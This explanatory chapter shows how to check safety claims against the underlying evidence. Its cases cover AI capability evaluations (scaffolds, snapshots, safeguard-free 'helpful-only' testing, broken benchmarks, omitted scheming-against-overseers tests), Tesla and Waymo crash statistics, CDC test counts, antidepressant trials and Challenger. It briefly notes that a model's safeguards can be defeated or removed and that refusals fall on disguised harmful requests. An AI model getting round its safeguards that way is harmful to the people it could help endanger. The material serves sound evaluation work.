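Even when testers have the right snapshot, they may use it badly. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 contains a clear example, in a task where the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a computer chip. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold speedup would take a human expert about 1 hour, a 200-fold speedup about 8 hours, and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours.

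With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the model's best speedup was 190-fold, which Anthropic roughly estimated would take an expert a little under 8 hours to achieve. With an experimental scaffold, the same model reached 427-fold, which by the same estimates would take an expert more than 40 hours. Anthropic wrote that this suggested some "capability overhang", meaning that the available tools limited the model more than its own abilities did.

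The plot beside these results shows only the runs with the standard scaffold, so someone who glanced at it would conclude that the model had stayed below 200-fold. Anthropic says in the caption that the plot leaves out the 427-fold result, and it gives both figures in the text. A table that listed only the standard result would have been accurate but would have hidden the more worrying figure.

The 427-fold result shows that Opus 4.6 could do better than 190-fold, but not how well it would do with the best possible scaffold. It also doesn't show that the model could do 40-hour research jobs in general, because work on a kernel gives quick and exact feedback that most research lacks. Anthropic did not use the task to rule anything out, since the model had already passed the threshold of 100-fold on average with the standard scaffold. If a developer still relied on such a test, a scaffold change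 that doubled the result would be a serious problem.

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same model. Stein-Perlman compared scores on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI-research engineering tasks. Anthropic had measured 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two evaluators was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7. Anthropic had said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason for the difference and asked Anthropic to explain it.

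The comparison is useful because METR had no reason to make an old Claude model look strong. If an outsider gets a much higher score from an older model than the developer gets from its latest one, the developer can't use its result to rule out a capability until someone explains the difference. A matching score is weaker evidence that the developer's result is right, since two evaluators can make the same mistake.

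The number of attempts can matter as much as the scaffold. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, and later recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing more attempts can raise a score this much even when the model's skill is the same. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice system on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

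Whether the success rate over many attempts or for a single attempt matters more depends on whether the user can recognize a success. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so 30 low-effort attempts may be realistic, and Anthropic counted an Opus 4.6 cybersecurity challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 trials. A novice with 30 different laboratory protocols may not know which one works and might spend weeks trying each, so the single-attempt rate may be more realistic.

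### Results with and without safeguards

A refusal during a capability test reveals little about what a model can do. Evaluators therefore often test a "helpful-only" snapshot, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score shows roughly what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards or stealing it. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat requires a separate test on the version that people use.

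*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results both with safeguards on and with them reduced or removed. It found that most companies reported only one kind. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic had tested versions with fewer refusals but had not published results with the safeguards on. For Gemini 1.5, Google had reported only results with the safeguards on. OpenAI had reported both for o1.

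They illustrated the argument with four models from 2024. To measure knowledge, they used multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
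| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o complied far more often, so the knowledge scores alone would make the two look equally risky. The compliance rate of o1 was close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that similarity hides a difference in risk. Because o1 knew more than either, it would probably give better help to someone who got past its refusals, and its safety depended much more on its safeguards.

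Bowen and colleagues disclose a mismatch in their own exercise. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they tested the public versions with innocuous questions. If safety training had made a model worse at chemistry, or more reluctant to answer even harmless questions, its knowledge score would be too low. They also chose the cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily. The numbers show why both measurements are necessary, but they are not a safety rating of the four models.

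Whether the result with safeguards or the one without them matters more depends on how the developer releases the model. If people can use it only through the company's own service, the safeguards limit what they can get from it, and the developer can fix weaknesses when someone finds them. If the developer publishes the model for download, users can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take it back. The result without safeguards is then the better guide to what people could do with the model. That result is also the better guide to what could happen if someone stole the model.

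### The highest score of any snapshot

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, some with safety training and some helpful-only. Different snapshots did best in different areas. Anthropic considered all the snapshots' scores in its assessment and reported the highest score any snapshot achieved on many of the tests of dangerous capabilities.

Using the highest score from any snapshot is a cautious way to rule out a capability. If even the best snapshot falls short of a threshold, the released one probably does too, and an unlucky run or a late change in training is less likely to hide the capability. The highest score is likely to overstate what the released model can do, but overstating is the safer error when the aim is to rule something out.

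The same choice would make the model look more useful than it is. Suppose that five snapshots are equally good, and each would correctly answer half of all possible questions on a topic. On a test of 100 such questions, chance alone would typically move each score about 5 points up or down, and the highest of the five would average about 56%. A developer that advertised the highest score would therefore overstate the model's ability by about 6 points on average. A developer could also combine one snapshot's best result in biology with another's in programming, and so describe a model that doesn't exist. If a developer compares the best of ten new snapshots with a single old one, some of the apparent progress comes from the new model having more chances to score well.

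A report should label each result with the snapshot it came from, rather than rely on a single note at the front. Anthropic states in its introduction that every result comes from the final, public snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. A few pages later, it adds that many tests of dangerous capabilities use the highest-scoring snapshot instead. The two statements are compatible, but a reader comparing a biology score with a programming score has to find out which rule applies to each.

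Using the highest score among several snapshots allows only for differences between the snapshots, not for limits in how they were tested. If Anthropic had run ten snapshots on the kernel task with only the standard scaffold, it might never have seen a speedup close to 427-fold. A high score on an ability test also isn't a cautious estimate of how a model behaves. For a claim that a model rarely breaks its rules, the cautious figure is the highest rate of misconduct among the snapshots, which may not come from the most capable one.

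## Check that the data and the comparison fit the claim

Even when evaluators test the right version of a system, they may collect data that cannot support the claim. Many safety claims are comparisons, such as the claim that a car's software crashes less often than a human driver. This comparison is fair only if both crash counts cover the same kind of event and the same kind of driving, and are equally likely to miss a crash. Some of the best-documented failures of this kind involve driver-assistance software, because outsiders eventually obtained the data. With language models, the problem is often the test itself, which may have errors in its answer key.

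### The 40% fall in Tesla crashes

Autosteer keeps a Tesla in the middle of its lane. It is part of Autopilot, a driver-assistance package that requires the driver to stay attentive. In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a truck crossing the road. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated and found no defect. NHTSA also wrote in its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), that the cars' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

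NHTSA published the two crash rates but not the crash counts and mileage used to calculate them. Quality Control Systems, a data-analysis company, requested those figures in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying their release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". Quality Control Systems sued and received the data in November 2018. It published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

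NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag opened. It found 86 in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. Those figures give a fall of 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles to 0.81. The division is correct, but the 64.8 million miles left out a large amount of driving.

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last before installation and the first after. When the two readings matched, the installation mileage was known. When they differed, NHTSA excluded the miles in between from both totals, although some were driven before Autosteer was installed and some after. When the earlier reading was missing, NHTSA counted zero miles before Autosteer but still counted the crashes from that period.

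| Mileage record | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings, identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both readings, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

Another 135 cars had other gaps in their records and hardly affect the totals.

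About 41 million uncounted "before" miles would be enough to erase the improvement. At the "after" rate of 0.81 crashes per million miles, the 86 "before" crashes would have taken about 106 million miles, and NHTSA counted 65 million. The 8,881 cars with a gap had about 59 million unassigned miles, 2.6 times their counted "before" miles.

Some of those 59 million miles came after Autosteer, and counting them would lower the "after" rate too, so about 46 million would have to have come before Autosteer to erase the difference. The number needed could be smaller, because the 14,260 cars with only a later reading had also driven an unknown number of uncounted miles. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were concentrated among cars with very few counted "before" miles, and inferred that NHTSA had undercounted that side much more. That inference is reasonable, but nobody can determine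 from these records how many of the missing miles fell on each side.

Another option is to leave out the two groups that had crashes but no miles before Autosteer. Among the remaining cars, excluding the 135, the rate falls 11%, from 1.05 to 0.94. Most of the reported improvement therefore depended on cars for which NHTSA had no earlier mileage, and the 11% fall still depends on how the 59 million miles are divided.

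In the 5,714 cars with a known installation mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. The data omit cars that were scrapped after a crash before they could receive Autosteer, which makes the "before" rate too low. Oddly, the company's statistical model also found that cars driven further were less likely to have had a crash, which may mean that the records are unreliable. The company wrote that it could not judge how trustworthy the data were, and that NHTSA could have asked for data on the same models without Autopilot, which would have shown how crash rates changed over time for other reasons.

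The crash rates also included miles driven without Autopilot, a mismatch that complete mileage data would not have fixed. NHTSA had explained in a footnote that the rates covered all miles "and are not limited to actual Autopilot use", so a driver who never switched Autosteer on still contributed to the "after" figure. Yet when another driver died in March 2018 with Autopilot on, Tesla said the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%.

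NHTSA contradicted this in a May 2018 statement reported by Insurance Journal (2018), calling its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, since that might have called for further investigation. A rough comparison can be good enough for that purpose but useless for estimating how many crashes the software prevents.

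Tesla replied to the 2019 critique by saying that Quality Control Systems had "dismissed" the data from all but 5,714 cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. Randy Whitfield, the president of Quality Control Systems, answered in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* that he had accounted for all 43,781. Tesla's objection is a good one against anyone who quotes the 59% rise as a finding about all Teslas, but it doesn't answer the critique of the 40% fall, which used the whole data set.

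*NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* (Niedermeyer, 2019) raised the possibility that NHTSA staff had colluded with Tesla, but offered no direct evidence. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Claims Journal that an overworked agency had done a back-of-the-envelope calculation that took on more significance than anyone intended. The data fit his explanation fairly well, but they don't show why NHTSA kept the counts from the public for almost two years.

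### Tesla's own safety figures

In 2018 Tesla began publishing its own crash rates. For the last quarter of that year it reported one crash for every 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one for every 1.6 million miles without it. These figures at least separate driving with Autopilot from driving without it. But Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's Autosteer feature only on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, while people drive without Autopilot on all kinds of roads.

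The type of road alone could produce a difference of that size. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and Teslas crash once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, Autopilot would show one crash per 3.1 million miles. If 40% of manual miles are on highways, manual driving would show one per 1.4 million. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe as manual driving.

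Tesla later made stronger claims for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets but still needs a driver to watch it. In July 2025 its chief financial officer called a car on FSD "10x safer". That November, Elon Musk showed shareholders a chart with a claim of 85% fewer crashes. According to figures TeslaMagz took from Tesla's new safety page, cars on FSD went 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with 2.3 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features and 699,000 for the average American driver. The FSD rate was much the same in a February 2026 update, which Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

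FSD cannot explain the whole gap between Teslas using it and the US average. By Tesla's own figures, a car on FSD does 7.3 times as well as the average, but a Tesla driven by a person already does 3.3 times as well. FSD therefore does 2.2 times as well as manual driving in a Tesla. The factor of 3.3 must come from the cars, the drivers, the roads or the way Tesla counted.

The way Tesla counted crashes may explain most of the claimed safety advantage. Tesla compared crashes of its own cars in which airbags opened with federal data on tow-away crashes, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters calculated that this mismatch inflated the claimed safety by a factor of three, in an investigation The Telegraph India published as *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Dividing 7.3 by three would leave about 2.4. The federal data also had a category for airbag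 crashes, which Tesla could have used instead.

Vehicle age also skews the figure in Tesla's favor. The average American car is more than 12 years old, while the average Tesla is about four, and newer cars from every manufacturer have features that prevent crashes. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called Tesla's report "marketing puffery". Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters took a similar view.

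In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA, published by Markey's office (2026). They added that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the software was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers toward a barrier and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla leaves that crash out of its FSD total and may count it against manual driving.

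NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from an earlier investigation of Autopilot, gives a rough idea of how much the window might matter. It describes 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. A five-second window would have included the 43 crashes that happened less than five seconds later and might have missed the other 12. The share could be quite different for drivers who take over because they see danger coming, since the drivers in these crashes didn't know they had taken over.

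Some crashes never reach Tesla's records. Tesla learns of a crash through a mobile connection, which fails if there is no signal or if the impact breaks the antenna. NHTSA found crashes in which Autopilot was on that Tesla had not learned of this way, and wrote that the gaps left the true crash rate uncertain. Tesla also mostly receives data only when an airbag or a similar device has fired, and NHTSA calculated that airbags open in 18% of the crashes that police record. These gaps matter more when Tesla compares FSD with federal data, which come from other sources, than when it compares FSD with its own manually driven cars, since the same gaps affect both groups of Tesla cars.

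The senators wrote that Tesla may have chosen the misleading crash category on purpose. The availability of a better category is consistent with either intent or carelessness. The senators had a stronger basis for complaining that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, because without mileage an outsider can count crashes but can't calculate a rate. They asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA responded to requests for comment on the letter, according to CNA's *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*.

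Tesla defends its method in general terms on its methodology page. It says that it kept data processing to a minimum, that differences between its data and the government's make some assumptions unavoidable, and that these could skew the US average in either direction. Tesla has a valid point about unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone to the police, so a count of police reports makes human drivers look safer than they are. But underreporting doesn't justify comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

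Tesla's more recent evidence, compiled for European regulators, uses better comparisons. EVWire reports that on North American roads in 2025 Tesla found 45% fewer major collisions with FSD on highways, 69% fewer on main roads, 50% fewer on urban roads and 40% fewer on local streets. Separating the road types controls for highway driving. A vendor's blog post, BASENOR's *Tesla Drops Massive FSD Safety Dataset Ahead of Oct 6 EU Vote*, describes the baseline as manual driving in Teslas on the same roads, which would also control for the age of the cars. These figures put the advantage between 1.7 and 3.2 times, well short of seven or ten.

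Even this comparison doesn't account for drivers choosing when to use FSD. Jacobs, citing the Reuters investigation in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable*, reports that drivers often turn it off when the driving gets difficult. If people take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles on every type of road are counted as manual driving. The FSD figures also reflect a driver watching and the software working together, so none of them can show how safe the software would be alone.

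The European mileage record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that its test fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". At the rate Tesla gives for its manually driven cars in North America, that distance would produce an average of about a third of a major collision, so a fleet no safer than those cars would probably have had none either. The wording also excludes any collision that Tesla blamed on something else.

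### Waymo's matched comparisons

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so no driver can take over for the difficult parts. Fortune (2026) reports that Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million miles. Reuters, which was very critical of Tesla's method, described Waymo's as comparatively rigorous.

In their published studies, Waymo's researchers compare its cars with human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, and adjust for how much time its taxis spend in each neighborhood. They compare the same outcome for both groups, such as crashes in which an airbag deployed. For less serious crashes, they also correct the human figures for unreported crashes. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have used recent-model cars as a second baseline, to find out how much of Waymo's safety advantage comes from its newer vehicles.

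In 2024, researchers from Waymo, universities and the insurance industry published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist for studies that compare the crash records of automated cars and human drivers. Researchers who follow it define the crashes they count, match the human baseline to the automated cars' driving conditions, and disclose enough for others to judge the result. Tesla's comparison of airbag crashes with tow-away crashes would fail the first two requirements. Waymo staff helped write the checklist, so Waymo's compliance with it is not independent approval, but the requirements are sensible.

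Waymo's critics accept that its method is better than Tesla's but doubt that it settles whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune, wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Matching by area and type of road does not make every trip equivalent, and Waymo chooses where and when it operates. Its result also applies to the places it already serves and is weak evidence about a snowy city it has not entered. Waymo's 127 million miles are also too few for comparing deaths. American roads see roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have only one or two over that distance. The data therefore support the claim about serious injuries much better than they would support a claim about deaths.

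### The CDC's combined count of coronavirus tests

Public-health officials have made the simpler mistake of adding together counts of two different things. In May 2020 *The Atlantic* reported, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed, that the agency was combining viral and antibody tests for the coronavirus in its national totals. A viral test detects a current infection, while an antibody test detects the immune response to the virus and so mainly identifies people who were infected earlier. Several states, including Texas and Georgia, had also combined them.

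Officials were using the share of positive tests to judge how fast the virus was spreading and whether they were testing enough people. Suppose that in one week a state carries out 1,000 viral tests, 10% of them positive, and 1,000 antibody tests, 4% of them positive, for a combined rate of 7%. The next week the state triples its antibody testing, and nothing else changes. The combined rate falls to 5.5% and the number of tests doubles. The state appears to be testing far more and the outbreak appears to be shrinking, but 10% of viral tests are still positive.

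The 7% depends partly on how many tests of each kind the state carried out, so it is neither the share of people tested who are infected now nor the share who were infected in the past. Publishing the two counts separately would fix this, but a larger sample would not. Separating them would require no extra work if the laboratories have recorded which test they used.

An AI developer can do the same with refusals. Suppose Halden's chatbot refuses 99% of 900 blunt requests for dangerous help and 60% of 100 carefully disguised ones. Halden can truthfully report that the chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests. If it adds 1,000 more blunt requests to the test, the figure rises to 97% without any change to the chatbot. An attacker would disguise the request, so the 60% is the number that matters. When a report gives only an average, a reader should ask for the refusal rate on disguised requests.

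### Wrong answer keys, broken graders and leaked questions

Evaluators usually score a language model by comparing its answers with a key or by running a program that checks its work. If the key is wrong, a correct answer loses a point. A grading program can also reject code that solves the problem in a way the program's author did not foresee, or accept code that doesn't work.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and a model that could do 80% of the sound tasks would score 56%. A developer that took any score below 60% to mean a model lacked the capability would be wrong about this model. OpenAI has some interest in finding the test faulty, because its own models lose points on it,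 so it would be useful for someone without a model on the leaderboard to repeat the audit.

Epoch AI found an even larger problem in its own work. In June 2026 it corrected FrontierMath, the math test on which o3 had scored so differently before and after release, and reported errors in 42% of the problems. The share of wrong grades could be lower, because a model may fail a problem whether or not its answer key is correct. Still, scores from before and after the correction should not be compared directly, since some of the difference would come from changes to the test. Epoch deserves credit for publishing a figure that casts doubt on its earlier results.

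The effect of a faulty answer key on a safety claim depends partly on where the threshold came from. If a developer requires a fixed score, such as 80%, and a quarter of the answers in the key are wrong, even a model that knows every correct answer will probably score below that. If the threshold is the score of human experts who took the same flawed test, the experts lost points too, so much of the error cancels. It won't cancel fully if the experts and the model make different mistakes. For example, an expert who guesses what the examiner had in mind may match the key's wrong answers more often than a model does.

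Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, because benchmarks and their answers circulate on the web and developers train models on much of it. If a model has memorized the answers to 30% of a test and would get half of the rest right, it scores 65%, though it would score only 50% on new questions of the same difficulty. The best check is to write such questions and see how far the score drops. A developer can also search its training data for the test items, but a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases.

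These faults can make a model look more or less safe than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, wrong answer keys and overly strict graders lower the score, which makes the model look safer. Leaked answers and lenient graders raise the score, so if the model still falls below the threshold, the developer's safety claim is, if anything, cautious. Leaked questions are a bigger worry on a test of good behavior, because a model trained on the exact requests in a refusal test may refuse all of them but still comply with new harmful requests.

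Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark can bias the score. A developer that wants to show off a model's programming skill may examine only the tasks the model failed and discard those with broken graders. This can only raise the score, because every discarded task was a failure and the tasks that the model passed because of a lenient grader stay in. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous skill can lower the score by looking for faults only among the successes. An auditor should check both passes and failures, preferably without knowing which is which, and publish the score with and without the faulty tasks.

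## Look for results that were left out

A developer can run the right test on the right system, get a sound result and then not publish it. The report may give no sign of the omission, but other documents often show which tests to expect. A reader can use them to look for missing results in four steps.

1. List the tests the report ought to contain. The developer's report on its previous model shows what it knows how to test, its safety policy shows what it promised to test, and its rivals' reports show what other companies found practical.
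2. Mark the tests that are missing, and those that the developer mentions without giving a result.
3. Look for a stated reason for each gap.
4. Ask whether the missing results could have changed the conclusion.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, did much of the first two steps in 2025 by listing the dangerous-capability tests that seven developers had reported for their leading models.

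| Model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Scheming against its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported, for ability only |
| o3 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported, from an outside evaluator only |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Mentioned, no numbers | Mentioned, no numbers | None | None |
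| DeepSeek R1, Grok 3, GLM-4 | None | None | None | None |

"None" doesn't mean that a developer hid a bad result. xAI may have tested Grok 3 for hacking skill and not published the scores, or it may not have tested it at all. In both cases, a company deciding whether to use Grok 3 has no evidence from xAI about the model's hacking skill.

How much a missing result matters depends on the claim. Halden's chatbot scored below human experts on the four biology tests in its report and above them on the one it left out. If Halden argues that the chatbot is worse than experts at every relevant skill, the missing result defeats that argument. An average is less sensitive to a single missing result. If the chatbot refuses 97% of harmful requests across 19 equally large sets, and Halden left out a twentieth set of the same size, the overall rate would still be about 92% even if the chatbot had refused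 nothing in the missing set. A reader can often calculate this worst case without knowing the missing result.

### Unpublished antidepressant trials

In medicine, researchers have been able to compare published results with a nearly complete set of trial results. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), fix its methods in advance and submit the results. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched medical journals for each one.

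| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive.

Even if the doctor had known that 23 trials were missing and assumed that all of them had failed, the estimated share of positive trials would have been too high, at 48 of 74, or 65%. This is because 11 of the published articles presented as positive a trial that the FDA had not judged positive, by featuring a different result from the one the company had chosen in advance.

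Turner and colleagues also compared the size of the drugs' effect, measured as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% too high. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the inflation, and the way the journal articles presented their results accounts for about 0.04.

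The drugs still did better than a placebo in the full data, but the omissions changed the estimate of how much they helped, which matters to a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects. A reader could also infer a lot from the fact that a trial was unpublished, since 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were not positive, compared with about half of all the trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unwelcome results or the journals had rejected them.

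In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, journals reported 47% of the negative trials as negative, up from 11% in the earlier study. The published effect was too high by 0.05, down from 0.10, but the newer drugs also had a smaller true effect (0.24), so the published figure was still about 21% too high. In the meantime, trial registration had become mandatory, and a 2007 law had required companies to report results. The timing suggests that these rules helped, but four drugs are too few to be sure.

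The improvement was also uneven. Two of vilazodone's seven trials were positive, and the researchers could find only those two in a journal. A doctor who relied on journals would therefore have seen only positive results.

Readers of AI safety reports have no register of tests like the FDA's register of drug trials. They can list the tests they expect to see, based on the developer's earlier reports and policies and on rivals' reports, but this is a poor substitute because the list can't include a test that the developer invented, ran once and never mentioned.

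### The undamaged flights before Challenger

People can also leave out results by studying only the cases where a problem occurred. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, discussed whether to launch Challenger the next morning in exceptional cold. They worried about the O-rings, rubber-like seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints. Some O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and cold might make them too stiff to seal.

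The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission then added the flights without damage to the comparison.

| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
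|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Of the seven flights with damage, four were cold and three were warm. The danger becomes clear when the 17 undamaged flights are included, because all 17 were in warmer conditions. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence a little, since the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. But the pattern also appears in a count by air temperature in the Los Angeles Times (1986), where 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above had damage and every colder launch did. The forecast for Challenger's launch was between 26°F and 29°F, far colder than any earlier flight.

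The design writer Edward Tufte blamed Thiokol's engineers. He thought they had the necessary data but failed to display it clearly. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, replied in a 2002 paper with Robison, Hoeker and Young that the engineers did not know the launch temperatures of all the flights and had tried to get them. The engineers had still recommended against launching below 53°F, but Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA asked the company to reconsider. Boisjoly had a reputation to defend, but the Commission also attributed the partial comparison to managers.

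An AI developer that studies only its model's failures can make the same mistake. Suppose Halden finds 60 conversations in which its chatbot gave dangerous help, 30 in English and 30 in Welsh. If users held 100,000 conversations in English and 1,000 in Welsh, the chatbot's failure rate was 100 times as high in Welsh. Halden would miss this if it looked only at the failures, because they are split evenly between the two languages. When a report describes incidents, a reader should look for the number of comparable cases in which nothing went wrong.

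### The Energy Department's climate report

A review of scientific literature leaves out results when it omits other people's studies. On 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy released a report on greenhouse gases by five scientists known for disagreeing with mainstream climate research. Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025) explained that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was using the report to support its planned repeal of the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on emissions.

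More than 85 climate experts responded with a review of over 430 pages within the month allowed for comments. In *Summary for Policy Makers*, the review's organizers, Dessler and Kopp (2025), accused the five scientists of "pervasive problems with misrepresentation and selective citation". RCEI, a climate institute at Rutgers University, singled out two of the claims that the reviewers called misleading or wrong: that extreme weather shows no trends and that carbon dioxide brings broad benefits.

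Authors can support claims like these by choosing what to count. Extreme weather includes heat waves, floods, hurricanes and tornadoes, and the evidence for a trend is much stronger for heat waves than for tornadoes. Extra carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, but harvests also depend on heat and drought.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gave a more specific example from his own work. In 2019, he and his colleagues found that most past climate models had predicted later warming well. He complained that the Energy Department's report left out this finding and used a single chart from the paper's supplementary material to cast doubt on the models. Anyone can check a complaint like this by reading the paper.

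Two of the five authors told reporters that they welcomed the experts' review. Steven Koonin said he had not yet read it in detail, but that it looked like the kind of discussion he had hoped for (The Japan Times, 2025). Judith Curry was harsher about the wider reaction, complaining in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) of "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and professional societies.

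Critics can select evidence too. Roger Pielke Jr., whose research the report cites, writes in *Well Cited* that the climate news site Carbon Brief emailed a colleague of his to ask for examples of research that the report had "falsely or misleadingly characterised". A request like that will collect only the bad citations, much as the managers' comparison before Challenger included only damaged flights. A fairer check would take a random sample of the report's citations, compare each with the original study, and publish how many were accurate. The checker would also have to search the literature independently for relevant studies that the report never cited, since the sample wouldn't include them.

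The lawsuit over the report was about how the group of five had worked, and it did not settle whether the report's citations were selective. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the group had worked in secret, violating a law that requires federal advisory committees to hold public meetings and open their records. The Energy Department replied that the law did not cover a group assembled to exchange facts with an official, and that the case was moot because the group had disbanded. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled against the department on 30 January 2026. Records released on the judge's orders indicated at least 18 secret meetings, according to TribLive. The judgment also dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence against it, according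 to the Climate Litigation Database's summary.

The ruling therefore concerned how the group worked, not the accuracy of its citations. Public meetings would have let outsiders point out missing studies before the department published the report.

### The best of many variants

A developer can also leave out whole versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena, the website where a chat-tuned variant of Llama 4 had ranked second, let a few large companies test many private variants and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it launched Llama 4.

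The winning variant usually scores highest partly by chance, as does the highest-scoring of several snapshots. Suppose that ten variants all deserve a score of 1,200, and that chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 1,215 on average, although it is no better than the other nine. With two variants the expected excess is about 6 points, and with 27 it is about 20.

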